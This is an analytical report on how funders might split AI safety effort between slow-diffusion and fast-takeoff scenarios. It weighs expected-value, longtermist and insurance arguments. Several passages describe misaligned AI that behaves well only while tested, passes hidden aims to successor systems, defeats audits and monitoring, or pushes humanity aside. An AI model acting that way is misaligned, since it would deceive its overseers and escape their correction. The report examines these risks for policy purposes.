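# How to Divide AI Safety Effort Between Normal-Technology and Fast-Takeoff Worlds

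## What are the two worldviews, and what is being divided between them?

AI safety is the work of reducing the harms that artificial intelligence could cause, which range from a faulty diagnosis in one hospital to the loss of human control over the technology. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund this work, but none of them can fund all of it. Researchers who follow the field closely disagree about what the next ten or twenty years will look like. Some expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Others expect AI systems to take over AI research and then, within months or a few years, far surpass human ability. Foundations planning grants and ministries drafting bills have to make decisions before anyone knows who is right.

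The best-known statements of both views appeared in April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, sets out the normal-technology view. It was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents the fast-takeoff view. In this report, a "normal world" is one that turns out as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and a "fast world" is one that turns out as the *AI 2027* team expects.

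### The normal-technology view

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by separating several processes that are often lumped together as "AI progress". Methods are the underlying techniques, such as large language models. Applications are the products that companies build with them. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, often with changes to firms, norms and laws. Methods can improve very quickly while the other three move at their own pace, and people feel the benefits and harms of AI in those later stages.

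Several things slow the later stages. Buyers and regulators have reason to be careful where errors can kill. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the model was partly inferring the diagnosis from the treatment. Learning by trial and error is also slow when the trials are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by repeatedly driving and collecting data, but this took more than two decades because nobody could safely let a half-trained car practise at scale.

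Organisations change even more slowly. Factory owners who replaced steam with electric power gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years after Edison's first generating station, once owners had rebuilt factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of the same lag in AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

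In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the slowest stage is the reorganisation of work, which takes decades and has hardly begun even in software engineering. He said the framework holds unless some discontinuity breaks the pattern of past technologies, and the candidate he named was recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps to build the next. He doubts that self-improvement alone would break the pattern. New medical treatments, for example, must go through clinical trials that often need thousands of people and take ten to fifteen years, and computation cannot replace those trials.

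The label "normal technology", which many readers have misunderstood, allows for enormous change, since it also covers electricity and the internet. It allows for surprises too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that most observers did not foresee the mental harm some people suffer from flattering chatbots, while the AI-driven election manipulation that many had forecast did not happen. They present their picture as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it, so a funder has no odds to use in a calculation.

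Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control, and their reasoning on this point shapes all their policy advice. They think disaster takes two steps. Growing capability first gives an AI system power, and that power then leads to loss of control. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly take the first step for granted and concentrate on alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather block the first step, using familiar tools from engineering and computer security such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and rules that give a system access only to what its task requires. They also rely on commercial caution, since a firm that sees a system misbehave on small jobs will not give it large ones.

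### The fast-takeoff view

In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI agents in early 2027 that program well enough to do much of its research. Each better system speeds up the research that produces the next one, and by the end of that year OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a multiplier that compares the pace of AI research with the pace humans would manage unaided. The multiplier is 4 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence.

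Those numbers are forecasts within a story, and the team considers them tentative. In a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 50), Lifland gave a median estimate of two years for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence, with a roughly 20% chance that it takes ten years or more. None of this requires a sudden jump, since progress can be smooth and still too fast for institutions to keep up.

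The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds to the point about slow hospitals and factories by arguing that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that the three who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company faces little regulation, knows better than anyone how to use its own systems, and can put a new model to work on research the day it is ready. So the loop in which AI speeds up AI research can run to completion inside these companies before the rest of the economy has adopted the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this and still disagree, because they hold that capability in a laboratory has little effect until someone deploys it. The dispute is over whether a very capable system could gain power without going through slow institutions, or could speed those institutions up. The AI Futures Project thinks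 it could speed them up, for instance by helping its owners influence the bureaucracies that stand in the way.

The same group agrees that audits and monitoring are worthwhile while AI is near human level, because they buy time, but expects them to fail later. People who no longer understand the research cannot easily tell an aligned system from one that behaves well because it is being tested, and a misaligned system that designs its own successor can pass on its aims. The group argues that ordinary computer security assumes an enemy with limited skill and resources, and assumes that the defender's own tools are not working against it. Intelligence services cannot assume either, so they worry about the loyalty of their staff as well as their passwords. The group sees alignment as the defence that counts against a system far more capable than its overseers. This argument depends heavily on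 how capable AI becomes. The AI Futures Project concedes that the methods Narayanan and Kapoor favour might work indefinitely if AI stays weak and takes little initiative. Systems that levelled off at the ability of the brightest humans would still worry the group, because they would work many times faster than people and could be mass-produced. Anthropic, which develops AI, shares some of this worry, and its *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control.

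### Where the two teams agree

In November 2025, members of both teams published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines strong artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that people had been using in incompatible ways. Strong AGI means AI systems that can learn, adapt, generalise to new situations, operate autonomously and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. Such systems could do virtually everything humans can do just as well, but faster and more cheaply.

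Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI 2027 team agree that AI is broadly a normal technology before strong AGI. When AI automates one part of a job, people move to another part, and when it automates one part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck. Progress speeds up, but not dramatically. They also agree that strong AGI developed and deployed within the decade would not be normal at all, because a system that adapts as well as the best humans would also beat them to any new tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed or stopped being useful in such a world. The AI 2027 team thinks AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI.

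That leaves the teams divided over how likely such a system is and how it would come about. Narayanan and Kapoor think no one will build strong AGI in a laboratory by scaling up language models. They think it would take long interaction with the real world, which would limit the speed of development. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. The agreement between the teams makes it harder to divide a budget, because a fast-takeoff world may look much like a normal one until shortly before takeoff.

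### Worlds that fit neither forecast

Dividing a budget only between the two views would leave out some futures, because knowing how fast AI progresses would not reveal who controls it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* sorts scenarios by whether automated research drives rapid growth or progress plateaus into narrower tools, and by whether a single actor dominates development or several compete. It describes five core scenarios and ten endings.

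Progress could also be rapid without exploding. AI might automate most programming and much routine research, and keep improving quickly for a decade, while some of the work stays at human speed. Narayanan himself thinks self-improvement could soon bring large gains in speed and efficiency, where a computer can check the results, but much smaller gains in creativity, where it cannot. Lifland gives a one-in-five chance to a similar scenario, a takeoff of ten years or longer. He told AXRP that slower takeoffs are plausible but feel "less pressing", since people can do something about them later. This is too complacent about how quickly people will respond. Narayanan told the magazine Persuasion that research and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up with the massive effects of social media, and a response that slow would come after a ten-year takeoff had ended.

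Loss of control may also happen gradually. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Decisive risk comes from events such as an overt takeover by an uncontrollable system, while accumulative risk builds up as serious vulnerabilities develop and economic and political structures erode. Narayanan and Kapoor place their concerns closer to the accumulative kind, though they think such harms are unlikely to be existential. If they are wrong about that, AI could develop at the pace they forecast and still cause an existential catastrophe. Gradual progress to strong AGI raises a similar difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor consider strong AGI too distant to plan for, but the AI Futures Project replies that a crisis two generations away would still be a problem for our children.

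### The risks each view puts first

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, then argue that other harms matter far more than catastrophe in a normal world. These are the large social harms that past technologies have also brought: job losses in particular occupations, inequality, entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance, a weaker press and democratic decline. People and organisations cause these harms by pursuing their own interests, and AI amplifies them. Catastrophic misalignment comes last on their list because they consider it speculative, meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of striking the Earth until further measurements resolved the matter.

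AI 2027 ranks misalignment near the top of its concerns. It warns that superintelligent systems could acquire aims their makers did not intend and push humanity aside once they have enough physical power. A fast takeoff does not have to end that way, but it could concentrate power even if alignment succeeds. In the gentler of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain slows down and aligns its AI, and a small committee of company leaders and officials ends up holding power over everyone else. Rivalry between the United States and China makes both outcomes more likely by tempting companies to cut corners, and secrecy keeps the public months behind.

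Both lists include concentration of power, but they differ on who would hold it. Narayanan and Kapoor mean dominant firms in a market with too little competition, whereas AI 2027 describes a handful of people with sole control of a superintelligence.

### Money, talent, political attention and restrictions

Safety effort consists of money, talent, political attention and restrictions. Money is the simplest to divide, because a funder can split it in any proportion. Talent is scarcer and slower to move. Someone trained to study bias in hiring software cannot switch next month to studying the internal workings of language models. Political attention is the time that legislators and officials give to a subject, and time spent on one bill leaves less for others. Restrictions are legal limits on what people may build, sell or release.

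The two camps also disagree about how existing effort is divided. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities and neglects downstream questions, such as how criminals actually use AI. The AI Futures Project replies that conference papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one, and that Microsoft alone reported more than 400 people working on responsible AI in 2024, compared with perhaps 125 alignment researchers across all companies. The figure of 125 is extrapolated from a 2022 headcount, so it deserves little weight. Much of the disagreement is over what to count, since Narayanan and Kapoor mean research that goes by the name of AI safety, while the AI Futures Project includes all research on harm from AI.

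Narayanan and Kapoor say "compromise is healthy" in research funding. A grant to study deceptive AI affects research on job losses only by leaving less money for it, and nobody has to accept the premise of either. Restrictions, however, also bind people who reject the premise behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit freedom based on contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they note that scholars with no commercial interest joined the opposition to California's AI safety bill for roughly this reason. The AI Futures Project doubts that Narayanan and Kapoor apply this principle consistently, since rules against discrimination by AI also rest on contested beliefs.

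Restrictions are also hard to divide. A government can fund two research programmes at half strength each, but a developer either needs a licence or does not, and nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) once they are public. Some restrictions do little unless several parties adopt them together. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If only one of them held back, the other could continue, and there might be almost no delay. Lawmakers can limit the harm from a mistaken rule by applying it only to the largest developers or giving it an expiry date, but while it lasts, it applies in full to everyone it covers, whichever world we are in.

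## Does a small chance of catastrophe justify large spending?

A funder who thinks the fast world unlikely may still have good reason to spend money on it. The usual argument multiplies four numbers:

*value of a safety programme = P(fast world) × P(catastrophe in a fast world) × share of that risk the programme removes × value of what it saves*

Multiplying the first three gives the chance that the programme prevents a catastrophe. The fourth converts that chance into money, so that a ministry or foundation can compare it with the programme's cost.

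For the fourth number, economists often use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death, not on the worth of a particular person. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reports that American safety regulators routinely use figures at least that large.

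This calculation uses made-up inputs and counts only Americans alive today. It assumes a 5% chance of a fast world, a 20% chance that a fast world ends in a catastrophe that kills everyone, and a safety programme that removes 1% of that risk. The programme then has a one in 10,000 chance of saving everyone. At $10 million a life, that is worth $1,000 a person, or $340 billion for 340 million people. A sceptic who gives the fast world a 0.1% chance but accepts the other inputs would still get $20 a person, or $6.8 billion.

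The sceptic's lower probability divides the answer by fifty. A less effective programme could reduce it just as much. If the programme removed 0.02% of the risk instead of 1%, someone who gives the fast world a 5% chance would also arrive at $20 a person. People argue much less about the share of risk removed than about the probability, but the share is at least as hard to estimate, because nobody has compared a fast world that had a safety programme with one that didn't.

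The $340 billion is an upper limit on the programme's total cost, not its annual budget, and a programme that costs less may still be a worse use of money than something else. The calculation also leaves out catastrophes in a normal world. If the programme reduces those as well, its value includes a second term, calculated in the same way from the probability of the normal world and the risk within it.

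The answer also depends on the dollar value placed on a life. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of human extinction using a method from Richard Posner's 2004 book on catastrophe, which values a statistical life at only $50,000. At that value, the 5% case is worth $5 a person, or $1.7 billion for the United States. A charitable foundation can instead compare the programme with other ways of saving lives. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. A one-in-10,000 chance of saving all eight billion people alive is worth 800,000 lives on average, and saving that many at $5,000 each would cost $4 billion. On the sceptic's estimate, the figures are 16,000 lives and $80 million. A foundation that could go on saving lives at GiveWell's price should therefore refuse to pay anything like $340 billion for the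 programme, even though it counts everyone in the world and the American government counts only Americans.

### Jones's estimate of what society should spend

Jones asks how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. He starts from a single 1% risk over about a decade and does not separate fast worlds from normal ones. That 1% happens to equal the 5% × 20% in the example above.

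In his model a typical person divides an income *y* between consumption and spending *x* on safety. After a period of *T* years, ten in the baseline, there is a one-off chance that everyone dies. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

*u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V*

Here *u* is the satisfaction that comes from consumption, *δ(x)* is the risk of extinction that remains after the spending, *V* is the value of the life the person still has ahead, and *β* is a discount for delay. Spending should rise until the last dollar given up hurts as much as the extra chance of survival helps. The remaining risk follows a curve with diminishing returns:

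*δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)*

The starting risk is *δ₀*, the share of it that money can remove is *φ*, and *α* sets how quickly spending removes that share. Jones assumes that half of the 1% risk is removable and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average American consumption. His baseline gives no weight to people who do not yet exist.

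With these inputs, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. He then changes one input at a time.

| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
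| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Twenty years until the risk arrives | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Making safety spending more effective can lower the best budget, as the 80% row shows, because a smaller sum achieves most of the possible risk reduction. Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random, including starting risks between zero and 2%. The average best budget was 8.1% of GDP. The best budget was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. The zeros came from runs that combined a low risk with ineffective spending. Starting from the baseline, either lowering the risk to 0.1% or making spending a fifth as effective is enough to reduce the best budget to zero.

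These percentages seem inconsistent with Jones's own inputs. GDP per person in the United States is around $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to contain a mismatch of units, because the equation for the best budget compares one year's spending with the risk reduction from ten years of spending. Every figure in the table comes from that equation. If all ten years of spending are counted, the first dollar in the baseline case returns about 40 cents, and the best budget is zero. With a starting risk of 5%, the lower of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, and everything else unchanged, the corrected equation gives a best budget of about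 8% of GDP a year.

Jones's simpler argument does not depend on that equation. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to escape a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is between 5% and 6% of GDP annually. But this is the price of removing the whole risk. Real programmes remove some fraction of it, and whether they are worth their cost depends on the size of that fraction. Spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade costs $8,500 a person, so it has to remove about a twelfth of a 1% risk to pay for itself. A programme costing $1 billion in total comes to $3 for each American and needs to remove only 0.003% of the same risk. For the sceptic, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.02%, it needs to remove about 0.15% of that smaller risk. The argument therefore supports the first few billion dollars much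 better than it supports a budget the size of a large government department. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he could not say what the right number was.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach an even larger sum because they leave out how effective the spending would be. They compare a world that develops transformative AI at some risk of extinction with a world that is certain to enjoy its benefits but gives up a fraction of consumption every year, forever. Even with risk estimates as low as those of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic among AI researchers, they find that an ideal planner would give up at least 10% of consumption for that certainty. This figure measures how much safety is worth and doesn't show whether that much spending could achieve it.

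Jones relies on a comparison with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He admits that 4% was not clearly the right amount. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises other doubts in his conference slides on the paper, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025). Covid-19 killed identifiable people, and everyone knew roughly what the precautions would cost, but it is much less clear what spending on AI risk would buy. Lashkari adds that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops, so a safety budget cannot be set separately from a decision about how fast to build.

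In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) asks whether governments behave as though extinction costs as much as Jones assumes, using asteroid defence as an example. She roughly estimates that American spending on planetary defence has lowered the chance of an impact that destroys the United States by about 12 in a million over ten years, at a cost of up to $3 billion. That implies a value of about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the figure she takes from Jones. One explanation is that people do not regard extinction as the sum of eight billion separate deaths, and another is that voters struggle to judge very small probabilities. Free-riding may also play a part, since a country that deflects an asteroid or makes AI safer protects every other country as well. Anyone who cites the regulators' $10 million as society's revealed preference has to explain why spending implies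 a lower value per life when the danger is extinction. This does not show that $0.75 million is the right value, since governments underspend on many things.

### Counting people who do not yet exist

Apart from one row in Jones's table, the calculations so far have counted only people alive today. Longtermists hold that future people matter too, and that there could be enough of them for their interests to dominate the calculation. In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave what he considered a conservative estimate. If the Earth supports a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for a century, the future contains 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe by one-millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. On those numbers, almost any work on extinction would be a better use of money than almost anything else, and it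 would hardly matter whether the fast world has a 5% or a 0.1% chance.

David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count equally but disputes the arithmetic. Bostrom's multiplication works only if the money gives humanity a chance of lasting the full billion years, which means surviving the risk of extinction in every century. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving all ten million centuries, humanity must keep the risk in each below about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%. The seemingly tiny change Bostrom describes would therefore require cutting the risk by a factor of about 100,000 and keeping it there, mostly in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

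In a companion paper, *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad turns this into a general problem for people who think the risk is high. Let each century of human life have the value *v*, and let each century carry the same risk *r* of extinction. Surviving the present century is then worth *v/r* on average, since a species that faces a risk of *r* every century can expect to last about *1/r* of them. Now suppose a programme removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and has no effect on later ones. It raises the chance of survival by *f × r*. Multiply that by *v/r* and the risk cancels out:

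*value of the programme = f × r × v/r = f × v*

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. A higher risk makes help more likely to be needed, but it also means that the people saved will probably face another catastrophe soon afterwards. If a programme removes a fixed number of percentage points rather than a fixed fraction, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one percentage point off a 20% risk is worth a twentieth of a century, compared with half a century for a 2% risk.

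Thorstad tests whether other assumptions could restore the larger estimates. In one case, each century is more valuable than the last because populations grow and lives improve. If value grows with the square of time, removing a tenth of a 0.2% risk is worth almost 50,000 times the present century, but removing a tenth of a 20% risk is still worth less than five times. He also considers a programme that cuts the risk in every future century by a tenth, which would be hard for anything people do today to achieve. At a 20% risk, that programme would be worth five-ninths of the value of one century.

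The long future that a successful AI safety programme saves is also worth less if a pandemic or a nuclear war is likely to end it anyway. Estimates for pandemic prevention show how large this effect can be. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated what a $250 billion programme against engineered pandemics would achieve, and one of their methods gave a cost of between $18 and $50 for each year of life saved. Thorstad redid the calculation assuming that humanity faces a 20% risk per century from all causes together. The cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. At a total risk of 1% per century, the cost hardly changed.

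The longtermist argument is strong again if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. It holds that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level once humanity has learned to manage its new technologies. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth a thousand centuries, and removing a tenth of the present risk is worth twenty centuries instead of a tenth of one. Someone who expects a fast takeoff could argue that an aligned superintelligence would end the dangerous period by protecting people from everything that came later. That is possible, but it is an extra claim about the next several thousand years, and evidence that AI research is speeding up does not support it. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported in general. One reply to him, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues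 that the background risk may be far lower than he supposes, well under 0.1% a year, and that it would be overconfident to assign a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

This dispute doesn't affect the calculation for living people, which doesn't count anything after their deaths. Thorstad also doesn't claim that reducing the risk is worthless. One per cent of a century of human life is an enormous amount by any ordinary standard. His objection counts against the claim that extinction risk outweighs poverty or disease by so many orders of magnitude that a funder can skip the comparison. To make that comparison, a funder needs to know the probabilities.

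### Can anyone put a probability on it?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think nobody can credibly estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. A car insurer can estimate risk from a reference class, a large set of similar past events, and a poker player can calculate odds from an exact model of the deck. AI catastrophe has neither, so every estimate is a forecaster's personal judgement, and the estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor have similar doubts about the other terms in the expected-value calculation, including the share of the risk that a policy would remove. Limiting access to powerful AI, for example, might lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it, so that share could be negative.

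Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty when they class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, like the asteroid YR4. The astronomers' 2% chance that YR4 would hit Earth reflected the limits of their measurements, since the asteroid was already either on course or not. If an analyst gives nuclear war a 10% chance in the next decade, the number mostly reflects events that have not happened yet, and studying the present more closely will not settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore do not count nuclear war as speculative.

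The AI Futures Project replies that the probability of nuclear war is not as solid as this contrast requires. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. In a separate exchange, two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Forecasters of either danger lack the perfect foreknowledge that would make its probability zero or one, so they have to start from a rough base rate and argue about the adjustments. The AI Futures Project also complains of a double standard, since Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, which nobody can model precisely either.

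The group's other example is the first weeks of Covid-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One looked at the growth of cases in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. The other noted how many unproven assumptions that forecast needed and trusted the general rule that most alarming things do not happen. According to the AI Futures Project, the second camp was very uncertain but acted as if it were certain of being safe, and the category of speculative risk repeats that mistake.

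The AI Futures Project is right about the distinction itself. While the odds of asteroid YR4 hitting Earth stood at 2%, a planner had to treat them as 2%, whether the uncertainty came from limited measurements or from the future itself. The distinction does affect the value of further research, which is high when measurement can settle the question. That is a reason to study speculative risks early. It also bears on the separate decision of whether a funder should wait for better evidence, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend treating it as zero. They call for more research on risks, and for policies that do no harm if their own assumptions prove wrong.

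The AI Futures Project's Covid-19 example is weaker than it looks. Earlier pandemics provided a reference class, even if people at the time declined to use it, and by March 2020 anyone could watch case numbers rise daily. The group admits that other scares, such as the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, came to nothing. One well-chosen disaster shows that treating uncertainty as safety can be ruinous, but not how often it is. A funder who responded to every alarm the way the group wishes people had responded to Covid-19 would soon run out of money.

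Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the probability estimates are imprecise, and this matters more than their opponents acknowledge. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is harder to forecast than nuclear war but regards this as a matter of degree. The degree matters for a budget. If forecasters disagree by a factor of two and a half, as the middle half of them do on Metaculus, the budgets they recommend will differ by about as much. Lowering the probability fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, cuts the budget from $340 billion to $6.8 billion, even with the other three numbers unchanged. Surveys do not resolve such disagreements. Lashkari lists ways that question wording and respondents' habits can distort the answers Jones relies on, and asks whether a cautious planner should use a range of probabilities instead of one.

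A funder can also use the same multiplication to work out how likely a fast world would have to be for a programme to be worth its cost. Assume, as before, that a fast world carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and that the programme removes 1% of that risk. Counting only the benefit to living Americans, a $1 billion programme is worth its cost if the chance of a fast world is above about one in 7,000. Many people who could not say whether the chance is 1% or 10% would be comfortable saying that it is higher than that. For a $300 billion programme the threshold is a little over 4%. Reasonable people disagree about whether the chance is that high, and no available method will settle the disagreement. Some rules for dividing a budget do not use probabilities, and they are most attractive in cases like this one.

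A break-even calculation is less useful for restrictions than for research grants. A grant that achieves nothing wastes only the money spent on it. But a licensing rule can increase the risk of catastrophe, in which case a higher probability of a fast-takeoff world strengthens the case against the rule. A funder needs to know whether a policy reduces or increases the risk before treating the size of the danger as a reason to adopt it.

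### Pascal's mugging

Some critics suspect that the argument is a trick, in which a big enough disaster justifies anything, however unlikely the disaster is. In a philosophical thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with an immense reward. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small a chance you give him of being honest, he can promise a reward so large that, multiplied by that chance, it exceeds the contents of the wallet. Maximizing expected value would mean handing over the money, and nearly everyone concludes that something has gone wrong with the reasoning. The general fault of letting tiny chances of astronomical gains decide everything is called fanaticism, and Thorstad lists rejecting it among the possible replies to longtermism.

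The mugger needs two things: a probability far below anything that people normally act on, and a prize without a limit.

The probabilities of catastrophe in this debate are far larger than that. The example used 1%, and the surveyed AI researchers gave medians of 5% or 10%. Jones notes that Covid-19 carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. A safety regulator would take even the sceptic's 0.02%, or one in 5,000, seriously in a drug or an aircraft. Governments act on much smaller risks. Chevalier cites a chance of about one in 700,000 per year for an asteroid strike that might bring down civilisation. She also mentions a 2023 survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroids.

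The chance that a particular programme prevents a catastrophe is smaller, so the worry is more serious here. In the example, that chance was one in 10,000. For a $1 billion programme that only just breaks even, it is about three in ten million, and for a single grant within that programme it is lower. But one engineer on an asteroid mission or one aircraft inspector also has a tiny chance of preventing a disaster, and nobody objects to their salaries on those grounds. Small contributions add up to a programme whose chance of success is not absurdly small. However, engineers have deflected an asteroid and measured the result, whereas the share of AI risk that a grant removes is a guess. Someone who guesses one in a million because it sounds modest may be overestimating the grant's effect by a factor of a thousand.

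If the calculation counts only people who are alive, the stakes cannot exceed eight billion lives, so a small enough probability produces a small sum. If the fast world has a chance of one in a billion, the worked example gives $6,800 for the entire United States, and a funder can turn that down without a special theory of rationality. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives replace the number of people alive, the same one-in-a-billion chance is worth 20,000 lives, or $200 billion at the regulators' price. Assuming that people settle other planets makes the figure larger still. *Extinction risk and longtermism* answers that longtermists can make their case without tiny probabilities, which is true if the risk really is several per cent. But at that level of risk, the lives of people already born are enough to justify a good deal of spending, and the 10¹⁶ future lives add very little to the case.

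## In what sense is safety work insurance?

People who defend existential-risk work often compare it to insurance. A household insures its home without expecting a fire, and they argue that a society should likewise pay for AI safety even if it expects AI to be a normal technology. The comparison holds on one point, which is that it can be sensible to insure against an unlikely event. The economist Quiggin (2018) points out in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that climate scientists call an outcome "extremely unlikely" when its chance is 5% or less, and that most of the dangers people insure against fall in that range, including car crashes and death in any given year.

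Ordinary insurance, though, depends on conditions that extinction doesn't meet. Suppose 10,000 households each own a house worth $300,000, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing it to fire this year. An insurer can expect about ten fires and $3 million in claims, or $300 per household. The number of fires will very rarely pass twenty, so an insurer with modest reserves can charge $400 and pay every claim. Each household loses $100 a year on average by buying the policy, but buys it anyway because it would rather give up some money in years when it has plenty and receive a payout if its house burns down.

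Fire insurance works because fires are mostly independent, insurers can set prices from past fires, and the payout can replace the house. Extinction would hit every policyholder at once, so the risk couldn't be pooled. There is no past record from which to work out a price, and nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim. Safety work is also meant to reduce the chance of disaster, whereas a fire policy doesn't change the chance of a fire. And an insurer is bound by contract to pay, while alignment research may fail in a world where it is needed.

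### Shrinking the loss and lowering its probability

Economists have better terms than "insurance" for what safety work does. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) describes two things people can do about a danger besides buying insurance: self-insurance, which makes the loss smaller if it happens, as a sprinkler does, and self-protection, which makes the loss less likely, as safer wiring does. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies the same distinction to dangers that face whole countries.

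Backup systems and emergency response are self-insurance. If a hospital's doctors can work without its diagnostic software, a software failure will do less harm, though it is no less likely to happen. Alignment research is self-protection, since it aims to make a catastrophe less likely and does little to limit the damage once one has begun. Some measures can be either, depending on the loss. An automatic shut-off is self-insurance against an AI system misbehaving, because it limits the damage, but self-protection against losing control of AI altogether. Any measure against extinction has to be self-protection, because extinction can't be made less severe.

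The distinction matters more when money can't replace what is lost. Cook and Graham observed that Ehrlich and Becker's theory covered goods that a market values properly, and that economists had no similar theory for irreplaceable ones. Humanity is an extreme case of an irreplaceable good. A payout for its loss would be useless even to survivors, so only prevention is worth paying for.

### Does risk aversion favour prevention?

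A person is risk-averse if she would give up some money on average to avoid a bad outcome. Defenders of existential-risk work sometimes argue that society should be risk-averse about extinction and therefore spend more than the expected-value calculation recommends. This reasoning holds for self-insurance, but Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984) proved in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* that it can fail for self-protection.

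An example shows why. Two people each have $100,000 and face an 80% chance of losing $90,000. One cares only about the average result, while the other is risk-averse and values money by its logarithm, so falling from $10,000 to $5,000 hurts her as much as falling from $100,000 to $50,000. The table shows how three purchases affect them. Its last two columns give the certain sum the risk-averse person would accept in place of the gamble.

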